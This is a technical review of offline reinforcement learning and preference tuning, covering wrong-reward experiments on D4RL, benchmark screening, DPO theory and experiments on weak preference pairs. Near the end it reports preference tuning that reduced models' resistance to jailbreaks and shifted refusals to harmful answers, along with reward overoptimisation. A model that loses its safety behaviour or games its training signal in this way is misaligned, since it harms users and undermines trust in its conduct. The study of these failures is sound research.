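In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline learners on recordings with deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 MetaWorld tasks, using IQL, CQL, Decision Transformer and two provably pessimistic methods, ATAC and PSPI.

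The clearest results come from Hopper, a one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. With wrong rewards, ATAC often did much better than the recorded behaviour and a clone of it, and it sometimes beat the policy trained on the true reward. It also kept the robot upright for longer, although staying upright earns nothing under a zero reward and is penalised under a negated one.

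The effect varied with the method and the data. ATAC and PSPI generally learned good policies from wrong rewards on the medium datasets for Hopper and Walker, and IQL sometimes did. CQL almost always failed with wrong rewards on Walker. On the expert datasets for Walker and HalfCheetah, all five methods reached expert level regardless of the reward. On the medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker, wrong rewards usually gave worse policies than the true reward. On HalfCheetah's other datasets, policies trained with wrong rewards rarely did better than the recorded behaviour or a clone of it.

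### Why pessimism can stand in for a reward

In Li and colleagues' explanation, a pessimistic learner treats states outside the data as bad, so it learns a policy that stays among recorded states for as long as possible. They call this a survival instinct. In many datasets, doing so also happens to be good behaviour, which they call a positive data bias.

Hopper and Walker episodes end when the robot falls, so longer rollouts tend to have higher returns. In the medium Hopper data, the score is almost proportional to rollout length.

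Pessimism can overcome even a negated reward. Suppose every reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the worst possible return is −1/(1 − γ) = −100. A robot that stays upright earns a true reward of 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 50, which becomes −50 after negation. If a fall leads to states that the data don't contain, a fully pessimistic learner values the fall at −100. It therefore keeps the robot upright, because −50 is better than −100.

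The result depends on how the data represent a fall. If a fall ends the episode, its value is about 0, which is better than −50, so the learner should make the robot fall at once. Li and colleagues removed these final steps from the Hopper and Walker data when they trained on wrong rewards. Repeating the test on the original files could therefore give a different result.

They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises whatever reward it receives, among policies that stay within the data. If all those policies are nearly optimal, the reward hardly matters. HalfCheetah lacks the bias towards long rollouts because all its episodes last 1,000 steps. The medium-replay datasets come from many different policies, so there are many ways to stay within the data, and the learner needs a reward to choose between them.

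The MetaWorld tasks had a different bias. Successful rollouts ended with a signal that the task was complete, while failed ones timed out after 500 steps. ATAC and PSPI trained on wrong rewards still generally matched or beat behaviour cloning, so switching from D4RL to MetaWorld doesn't by itself solve the problem.

Li and colleagues propose a measure of the bias. Let J\* be an estimate of the best possible return, and let J_min be the lowest return that a method achieves across the three wrong rewards. The estimated bias is

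J\* / (J\* − J_min).

If J\* is 100 and the worst of the three policies returns 80, the bias is 5. If that policy returns 20, the bias is 1.25. If it reaches J\*, the bias is infinite. The estimate depends on the learner as well as the data. For example, CQL fails with wrong rewards on Walker, so it would give a much lower estimate there than ATAC. A control run with one method therefore can't validate another method's results.

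This is a serious problem for tests of preference learning, because if a reward of zero is enough to learn a good policy, a reward model trained on useless labels may be enough too. Particular caution is needed with DTR's high scores on D4RL, because DTR is built on Decision Transformer, which was mostly insensitive to reward quality on the datasets with a strong length bias.

### Screening tasks and building new ones

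Before testing OPRL, Shin, Dragan and Brown checked which D4RL tasks need a reward at all. They trained advantage-weighted regression (AWR) with the true reward, with every reward set to the dataset's average, and with every reward set to zero, and they measured a random policy for comparison. The table shows six of the 17 tasks in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

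| Task | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Merging traffic | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0.0% |
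| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |

The last column is the degradation, (T − B)/(T − W), where T is the score with the true reward, and B and W are the best and worst of the other three scores. If T is below B, the degradation is zero. For the medium maze, it is (134.6 − 44.8)/(134.6 − 30.5), or 86.3%.

Shin and colleagues set the threshold at 20%. They kept the five tasks used in OPRL's main experiments and rejected the other 12, including all five Hopper datasets and four of the five HalfCheetah datasets. They concluded that tasks with random data, or with recordings of many different activities, are the best tests of a learned reward.

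The screen is useful but rough. HalfCheetah with random data only just reached the threshold. On the kitchen task that was kept, training with the true reward and training with zero reward both scored 0.3 after rounding, so the case for keeping it is hard to check. Each score is an average of only three training runs.

A small gap can also mean that the learner failed with every reward. AWR scored 467.8 on the expert HalfCheetah data with the true reward. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) lists the average return of the expert rollouts for this robot as 10,656. The two papers may have used different releases of the data, but AWR evidently learned very little from the expert rollouts. A better learner might have benefited from the true reward, so a low degradation score doesn't prove that a dataset is unsuitable.

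Choi and colleagues built LiRE's datasets in response to the same problem. Besides MetaWorld, they used the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots. The datasets contain online learners' attempts, ranging from a beginner's to moderately successful ones, so a policy can stay close to the data without completing the task. The reward clearly matters on the MetaWorld tasks, since IQL did about twice as well with the true reward as with the one P-IQL learned.

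Changing the data also changes how good existing methods look. DPPO averaged 102.8 on D4RL's medium-expert datasets, above the nominal expert score of 100. On the eight MetaWorld tasks with 1,000 labels, its success rate averaged only 15.8%, well below both P-IQL and the online learners at the end of recording. On a simulated humanoid walking task, IQL's return was 250.9 with the true reward, while LiRE's was 104.1 with 500 labels. Neither gap would have been visible on a benchmark where wrong rewards work well.

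### The best rollout in each dataset

Even if the labels do matter, the composition of a dataset determines what a score of 100 means. D4RL rescales each raw return C to

100 × (C − C_r)/(C_e − C_r),

where C_r is the return of a random policy and C_e that of a reference expert. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) lists these as −20.27 and 3,234.3 for Hopper, and 1.63 and 4,592.3 for Walker. A score of 100 therefore matches the reference expert, not the best rollout in the data.

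The medium-expert datasets combine equal amounts of data from a medium policy and an expert. For Walker, Hu and colleagues report 1,190 medium and 1,000 expert rollouts, and Tu and colleagues report 2,190 in the combined dataset. For Hopper, the counts are 2,186 medium and 1,027 expert rollouts, and 3,213 combined. The combined datasets therefore appear to include every expert rollout, including the best one.

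This lets us check CPL's results with human labels. Hejna and colleagues used 100 human preferences for each medium-expert dataset and 500 for each medium-replay dataset. They compared CPL with P-IQL and with Preference Transformer, which fits a more elaborate reward model and then also uses IQL. The first two rows below are Hu and colleagues' returns converted to D4RL scores.

| | Walker, medium-expert | Hopper, medium-expert | Walker, medium-replay | Hopper, medium-replay |
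|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rollout | 82.7 | 64.8 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Best rollout | 109.1 | 116.1 | 90.0 | 98.7 |
| CPL | 109.2 | 109.1 | 48.3 | 72.4 |
| P-IQL | 99.9 | 88.6 | 71.6 | 60.2 |
| Preference Transformer | 110.2 | 86.7 | 76.6 | 78.9 |

On Walker's medium-expert data, CPL's score is essentially equal to the best rollout's. On the Hopper medium-expert data, it is 7 points below the best rollout and about level with the expert's average of 108.5. Preference Transformer's 110.2 on Walker is the only score clearly above the best rollout, but the margin is about 1 point and the reported variation is 0.8.

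Matching an expert with only 100 labels is still an achievement, and a policy that averages 109.2 is very reliable. But CPL's preference predictor may only have learned to tell expert segments from medium ones. In that case, CPL would have done much the same as keeping only the expert rollouts and cloning them. Cloning the top 46% of the Walker rollouts and the top 32% of the Hopper rollouts, which are the expert's shares of the data, would test this.

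The medium-replay datasets contain some excellent rollouts among many poor ones, and none of the three methods comes close to the best rollout. CPL falls short of it by 42 points on Walker and 26 on Hopper. CPL easily beats the average rollout, but it is far behind the top-10% clone on Walker and only slightly ahead on Hopper. Those clones scored 70.4 on Walker and 70.6 on Hopper in the Decision Transformer comparison. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker labels don't follow regret, because they came from one person who applied rules decided in advance.

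The same check weakens the case for DTR. Averaged over the three robots, DTR scored 73.6 on the medium data, 71.3 on medium-replay and 103.7 on medium-expert. The best rollouts average 78.9, 77.0 and 106.0, if HalfCheetah's mixture also contains all its expert rollouts. DTR scores higher than many other preference learners, but on average it doesn't beat the best recorded behaviour in any of the three groups.

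These maxima are fairly reliable. *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) reports the same best return for Hopper's medium-replay data, about 3,193, although it counts a different number of rollouts.

A learner may still be able to exceed the best return in its data on D4RL. The original benchmark paper, *D4RL* (2020), reports a return of 5,640.6 for one offline method using the true reward on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, while Hu and colleagues report 4,985.1 for the best rollout in that data. The comparison is only suggestive because the two papers may have used different releases of the dataset. A learner's preference for long rollouts would be unlikely to explain such a gain, since all HalfCheetah episodes are equally long.

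Researchers still use these datasets. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports results on all three robots and adds the puzzle game 2048 as a highly random task. It studies learning from rewards, where D4RL's familiar scale makes comparison easy, but the benchmark needs extra controls when it is used for preference learning.

### Labels, checkpoints and training runs

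Synthetic labels are cheap and make experiments repeatable, but they can help the learner more than human labels would. Labels computed from the true reward rank segments by exactly the quantity the experiment later measures. Labels computed from an optimal policy also contain information about which actions lead to reward later. Hejna and colleagues note that such labels should help P-IQL too, because a reward based on optimal advantages guides the learner at every step. A policy that exceeds its data with these labels might not do so with labels from people who misunderstand the task or care about something else.

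Adding random errors is only a partial remedy. When Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of their synthetic labels, LiRE's performance fell less than a simpler method's. On the lever task, LiRE with 30% of labels reversed still beat the simpler method with perfect labels. But random errors cancel out as labels accumulate, as long as most labels are right. If people consistently prefer a smooth but slow movement, more labels only reinforce the wrong reward.

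Reporting the best-scoring checkpoint can also inflate the learner's score. If a training run produces 20 equally good checkpoints and each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. Choosing that checkpoint also requires test episodes in the environment, as with CPL's MetaWorld scores. Li and colleagues tested only the final policy of each run, and Choi and colleagues averaged the last five, both of which are fairer than reporting the highest score.

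Results from only a few training runs are very uncertain. With 500 labels, LiRE scored 67.2 on the first button task, with a variation of 19.0 over six runs. If 19.0 is a standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47 to 87. With the same variation over three runs, the interval would extend about 47 points either way, making it almost useless. Shin and colleagues used three runs for their main experiments, and Li and colleagues used ten.

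### A test of extrapolation

A convincing experiment would start with recordings on which a constant reward fails, and then report seven things.

1. **The average and highest return in the data.** The measure should still vary among successful rollouts, as return and completion time do. If starting positions vary, the researchers should also run the policy from the best rollout's starting position, to check whether that rollout had an easy start.
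2. **Clones of the top 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%.** These should use the same type of network as the preference learner and the same amount of data. If the learner has 2,500 rollouts, the same behaviour policies could record 25,000, so that the top 10% also contains 2,500.
3. **A run without useful preferences.** A method with a reward model can use a constant reward. A direct method has no reward to replace, but it can train on randomly assigned labels. With CPL's λ term, random labels still make both segments more probable, so the result should be close to a clone.
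4. **A run with the true reward.** If this doesn't beat the best rollout either, the labels may not be the problem. The learner may be too weak, or the data may not contain the parts of a better policy.
5. **Human labels.** Several people should provide them, and the experiment should report the results beside those from synthetic labels.
6. **The states that the policy visits.** For each short stretch of behaviour, researchers can find the most similar stretch in the recordings. If the matches are close but come from different rollouts, the policy is recombining them. If they all come from one rollout, it is mostly copying. If there are no close matches, the policy has gone beyond the recorded behaviour. Rollouts left out of training can show how close a match to expect.
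7. **Final policies from at least ten training runs.** The researchers should decide when to stop training before they see any true returns.

To support the claim, the policy's average return should exceed the highest recorded return by more than the uncertainty, and exceed the returns of all the clones. If the run without useful preferences does equally well, the policy may have exceeded its data, but the preferences don't explain why.

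None of the preference-learning experiments described so far meets all these conditions. Choi and colleagues' comes closest. It uses data on which wrong rewards are meant to fail, includes runs with the true reward, averages late checkpoints over six training runs and adds a small test with human labels. *Adversarial Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses data chosen for this purpose. Tu and colleagues use crowdsourced labels and evaluate final policies, but they test on D4RL. Hejna and colleagues report the data's average performance and the results of two cloned policies for MetaWorld, but no run with a constant reward.

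OPRL has the most direct evidence about how a policy differs from the recorded behaviour it learned from. Shin and colleagues took rollouts of a robot moving between random points in an open maze and used preferences over short segments to train policies that traced a 2 or a Z. In another maze, 25 questions were enough to teach a robot to take a longer route to its goal to avoid an area the user disliked. The plotted paths clearly show recombination, but the paper reports no returns for these tasks to compare with those of the best rollout.

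## Language models tuned on fixed preference pairs

When developers tune a language model on fixed preference pairs, the state is a prompt, the action is an answer, and each pair is two answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole answer as a single action because the text so far completely determines the next state. Top-fraction cloning becomes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the best answers, such as the chosen answer from each pair.

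A language model has learned from a huge amount of text, so even before tuning it may write better answers than those in the preference data. It would then exceed that data without having learned anything from it. To show that the preferences helped, researchers have to compare the tuned model with the same model before tuning, as well as with the people or models that wrote the chosen answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

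Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, is a special case of CPL that fits a language model to preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. It starts from the goal of earning a high reward r without moving far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before tuning. The policy should maximise

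average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. For any reward, the best policy is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. With y₊ for the chosen answer, y₋ for the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss for one pair is

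−log σ( β log(π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)) − β log(π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)) ).

Training lowers the loss by making the chosen answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference policy.

The rejected answers help show what was good about the chosen ones. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time.

| Answer | Quality | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers | Clone of the chosen answers | DPO with β = 1 |
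|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 23% |
| Y | 10 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 69% |
| Z | 0 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 8% |

The last column uses a formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They prove that if the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws, the policy that minimises the loss is proportional to

π_ref · (share of chosen / share of rejected)^(1/β).

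X is the most common chosen answer, but it is just as common among the rejected ones, so its frequency is not evidence of quality. A clone does not account for this, and its answers have an average quality of 6, against 8.1 for DPO. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and DPO gives Y almost every time. Y is far better than the average chosen answer, but only as good as the best one.

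### Preference pairs from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if neither is better than what it already writes. They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model from an openly published training recipe, taken just before preference tuning. The original recipe then uses preference pairs from much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen answer and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected one, with no judge.

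The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following.

| Preference pairs | Model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu before tuning | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several, mostly much larger | 57.2 | 63.0 |

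DPO did as well with the best of the weak pairs as with the original ones. The lead of 0.4 points is too small to mean much, because Geng and colleagues and the Tülu 3 developers each picked the best of several training runs.

In all three cases, the tuned model exceeded both its own earlier average and the average of the model that wrote the chosen answers. However, "weak" does not describe the Qwen 3B model well, because it was already better than Tülu on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On the MATH benchmark, it scored 63.1 to Tülu's 31.2, and tuning raised Tülu only to 42.6. On the four benchmarks where the 3B model was worse than Tülu, tuning added 7.3, 2.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points, together about 15% of the total gain. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from learning what the 3B model did better.

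The Qwen 1.5B pairs are a stricter test because the 1.5B model scored lower than Tülu on nine benchmarks. Tuning on its answers still improved Tülu on eight of them. The average gain was only 2.1 points, and more than a third of it came from MATH, where the 1.5B model was stronger than Tülu.

None of this shows that Tülu beat the best recorded answers. Most of the benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong, so on those no answer can beat a correct one. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the recorded answers from 1 to 5, and the 3B model's answers averaged 3.98. They don't report ratings for the tuned model's answers to the same prompts.

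### Was it the contrast?

Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone is the natural control, and Geng and colleagues ran it in several experiments. In one, they took a public set of preference pairs, removed every answer written by a model about as good as Llama 3B or better, and tuned two Llama models on the rest. They averaged the scores over eight benchmarks.

| | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
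| Before tuning | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Copying the chosen answers made both models worse, while contrasting them with the rejected ones made both slightly better.

The cleanest test tuned Llama 8B on pairs in which its own answers were chosen and Llama 3B's were rejected, so no chosen answer was better than what the 8B model could already write. DPO raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. It therefore mattered which model's answers were labelled as chosen, but the gain was only 0.4 points. Tülu may have gained more because it hadn't yet had any preference tuning.

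A model can also learn the wrong thing from a contrast. After tuning on the Qwen 3B pairs, Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest this happened because the 3B model resists jailbreaks less well than the 1.5B model (it scores 57.6, against 71.1), so the pairs favoured the less resistant model. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B and the Llama pairs still lowered Tülu's score to 82.0. The original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it to 79.1. All these datasets use the same prompts, which Geng and colleagues think may be part of the cause.

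### A proof for a simpler model

Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from two weak teachers can work in logistic regression with a flat boundary between two classes. Each model is a direction, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between it and the correct direction. Accuracy is 80% at 36 degrees, 70% at 54 degrees, and 60% at 72 degrees.

Suppose a student with 80% accuracy learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with 70% accuracy to those of a teacher with 60%. On average, each update moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions. The better teacher's direction is closer to the correct one, so this difference points partly towards the correct direction. The difference also contains both teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions these are nearly at right angles to the student's errors and do little harm at first. With these accuracies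 and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random pairs of teachers can improve the student.

The improvement can be tiny, however. If all the errors are exactly at right angles to each other, the student reaches at most 80.2% accuracy. If training continues long past that peak, the student's accuracy falls towards 57%, below that of either teacher.

The theory also does not explain why SFT made the language models worse. Under the same assumptions, moving the student a short way towards the 70% teacher alone would raise its accuracy to 81.8%, because independent errors partly cancel, as they do in the chess models. The contrast between teachers has a clear advantage only when the better teacher is misleading by itself. If both teachers are wrong more than half the time, copying either one lowers the student's accuracy, but training on the difference between them can still raise it.

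### How good must the chosen answers be?

Pan and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that DPO's success depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement.

They collected five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then varied one side of the preference pair at a time. The table gives the results for two sources of prompts, UltraFeedback and Open Assistant. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates, as judged by a language model and corrected for answer length. The averages also include four benchmarks that cover mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness.

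| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback, average | Open Assistant, AlpacaEval 2 | Open Assistant, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 12.7 | 54.5 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 59.8 | 15.2 | 53.5 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 60.2 | 17.0 | 55.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 62.5 | 17.4 | 54.9 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.3 | 20.9 | 56.6 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.0 | 19.6 | 56.1 |
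| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 18.7 | 55.2 |

Improving the chosen answers generally gave better models, while changing the rejected answers made less difference. But improving only the chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate these effects. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap about constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, whereas widening the gap with the chosen answers held constant added only 0.8 to 1.4. This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen answers matters apart from the gap.

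Even so, the UltraFeedback results support Geng and colleagues' main claim. Pairs made from the two worst answers to each prompt raised the average by 5.3 points, more than half the gain from the best pairs. The corresponding Open Assistant pairs lowered it by 1 point. The answers in those pairs were worse and closer together in quality, and either difference could explain the drop.

The two groups also agree that a wider gap eventually stops helping. Geng and colleagues tuned Tülu on 21 datasets, one for each pair of Qwen models between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The gaps in Pan and colleagues' data may have been past that point, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

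The two groups do disagree about how much it helps for chosen answers to be better than what the starting model writes. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit once the chosen answers were about as good as Tülu's own, while Pan and colleagues found that results kept improving as the chosen answers got better. About half of the difference between Pan and colleagues' low and best pairs on UltraFeedback comes from AlpacaEval 2, which has much less weight in Geng and colleagues' average of 11 benchmarks. Geng and colleagues also tuned the training settings separately for each dataset, while Pan and colleagues used the same settings throughout. Either difference could make the quality of chosen answers look more or less important. Strong chosen answers don't seem essential even on AlpacaEval 2. Tülu scored 36.1 there after training on the Qwen 3B pairs, about the same as the 36.5 that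 Pan and colleagues got from their best / worst pairs, although the two groups ran the test differently.

The last row of the table is equivalent to top-fraction cloning. On UltraFeedback, fine-tuning on the best answers gained 7.1 points and DPO gained 9.7, so most of the improvement didn't require rejected answers. The contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters most when the chosen answers are no better than the model's own, because copying them then tends to make the model worse.

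Pan and colleagues go further, arguing that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve. They point out that when β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, their formula reproduces the distribution of chosen answers. But their experiments used β = 0.1. Suppose a good answer makes up 50% of the rejected answers and 60% of the chosen ones, and a bad answer makes up the rest. With β = 1, DPO gives the good answer 60% of the time, but with β = 0.1 it does so 98% of the time. DPO can therefore be much better than the average chosen answer. The best chosen answer is a more plausible limit, but the formula doesn't prove that it limits a neural network, which can generalise to answers outside the data.

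### New answers judged with old labels

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early and well-known case of a language model exceeding human-written examples, but the model trained on its own new summaries as well as fixed data. It first learned to summarise Reddit posts by supervised fine-tuning. People compared summaries from several sources, including the current model and the human-written references, and a reward model learned from their choices. PPO then trained the policy on new summaries that it generated and the reward model scored. The researchers could repeat the whole cycle with new comparisons. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references, which shows that the model beat typical human examples, but not that it beat the best summary anyone had compared.

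In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how much that kind of practice adds. They had a model with 11 billion parameters relabel four public sets of preference pairs, so that its preferences could serve as the ground truth. The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online version, a preference model of the same size first learned from those pairs, then labelled new pairs of answers that the policy wrote during training. Both versions used the same loss, a relative of DPO's that pushes the gap between the chosen and rejected answers towards a fixed target.

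Tang and colleagues scored each policy by how often the 11-billion-parameter judge preferred its answers to those of a fixed baseline, over 2,048 prompts. The online policies reached a higher peak score on all four datasets, and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The team tried many settings for the offline version but only one for the online version, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap. Both versions eventually got worse through overoptimisation.

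The online version had no extra information from the judge, since its preference model learned from the same labels. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the online version's advantage.

- **More varied data.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. This helped little, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where it closed most of the gap.
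- **Better answers.** They sampled new pairs from the final online policy and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. A policy trained offline on these pairs was only slightly better than the starting model.
- **More accurate judgements.** The preference model was better at picking the preferred answer than a policy of the same size. But among the offline policies, those that were better at picking answers didn't write better ones.

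Offline training did improve when its data came from a policy close to the starting model. This suggests that pairs are most useful when they contain answers the policy is currently likely to write, because the labels can then correct the mistakes it is making. Geng and colleagues saw something similar when they tuned Tülu on answers from Qwen 72B paired with answers from Qwen 32B or 14B. Tuning made Tülu worse, even though both answers in each pair were much better than its own.

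Developers can make fixed data more like the model's own answers without generating new ones throughout training. Before tuning, Pan and colleagues had Tülu write eight answers to some of the prompts, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best one with the original chosen answer. Doing this for 10% of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and 20% brought no further gain. Tülu's answer became the chosen one whenever it scored higher, so part of the gain may come from better chosen answers.

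Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the gap. The objective behind DPO penalises moving away from the reference policy, with the penalty averaged over answers the policy itself generates. DPO's loss contains only recorded answers, so a policy can put 80% of its probability on an answer that nobody compared without changing its loss, as in the earlier example with three actions. If that answer is rare under the reference policy, an online method would sample it, incur the penalty, and move back, even without labels for it.

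DPO provably needs global coverage to guarantee that it finds the optimal policy: the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) must stay below some limit for every possible policy and answer. Online methods need such a limit only for policies close to the reference. Global coverage is a very demanding condition for text because the ratio can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, as the coefficient for whole rollouts does.

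HyPO applies DPO to the fixed pairs and calculates the KL penalty from new answers, which need no labels. In the reported experiments, it beats DPO on summarisation and general chat benchmarks. So some of the benefit of online training may come from keeping the policy near the reference rather than from finding better answers.

### When both answers become less likely

DPO can lower its loss while making the chosen answer less likely. If the chosen answer's probability falls from 40% to 20% and the rejected answer's falls from 30% to 1%, the ratio between them rises from 1.3 to 20. The other 79% of the probability is then on answers outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in the chosen answer's probability likelihood displacement.

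This is also how DPO can go beyond its data. Suppose that answers differ only in their number of headings, from one to six. The policy has one adjustable weight, w, and gives an answer with k headings a probability proportional to exp(wk). At first w is 0, so all six kinds of answer are equally likely. The data contain one pair, in which three headings beat two. Raising w to 1 makes three headings 2.7 times as likely as two, which agrees with the label. But the probability of three headings falls from 17% to 3%, and that of six rises to 63%. If more headings are always better, the policy now beats everything in its data. If four is ideal, most of its answers have too many. Three headings would beat two in both cases, so the pair can't distinguish between them.

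Geng and colleagues ran a very similar experiment with a real model. When asked to include bold section headings, Llama 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. They tuned it on answers with two or three.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three over three | 6.1 |

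No answer in the data had more than three headings, so by this measure the policy far exceeded both the best behaviour recorded and its own starting level. This result is one of the clearest cases of extrapolation from fixed preferences. It is also a warning, because the labels indicated which direction was better but not where to stop, and the tuned model put almost every word in bold.

Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO update leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if that answer never appears in the data. This seems to rule out behaviour better than the best in the data, but the proof assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately. In a neural network, all answers depend on the same weights, so a change that favours one answer also affects others like it. The probabilities must also add up to 1, so if both answers in a recorded pair become less likely, some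 other answer must become more likely.

Song and colleagues argue that a fall in the chosen answer's probability can be desirable. If all the recorded answers are mediocre, a policy can only improve by moving probability away from them, and a model that generalises well can move it to better answers. Without such generalisation, DPO can make poor unrecorded answers more likely. A fall in the chosen answer's probability therefore does not by itself mean that training has failed. Tang and colleagues saw it in all their experiments, including the online ones that produced the best policies. Geng and colleagues saw the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fall when they tuned Tülu on Qwen 72B's answers paired with those of the 32B or 14B model, and performance fell too.

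The probability can even go to answers with the opposite meaning. *Unintentional Unalignment* reports that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO to refuse unsafe prompts, probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers, and the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The paper traces the problem to pairs whose two answers have very similar internal representations in the model. Removing those pairs largely prevented it.
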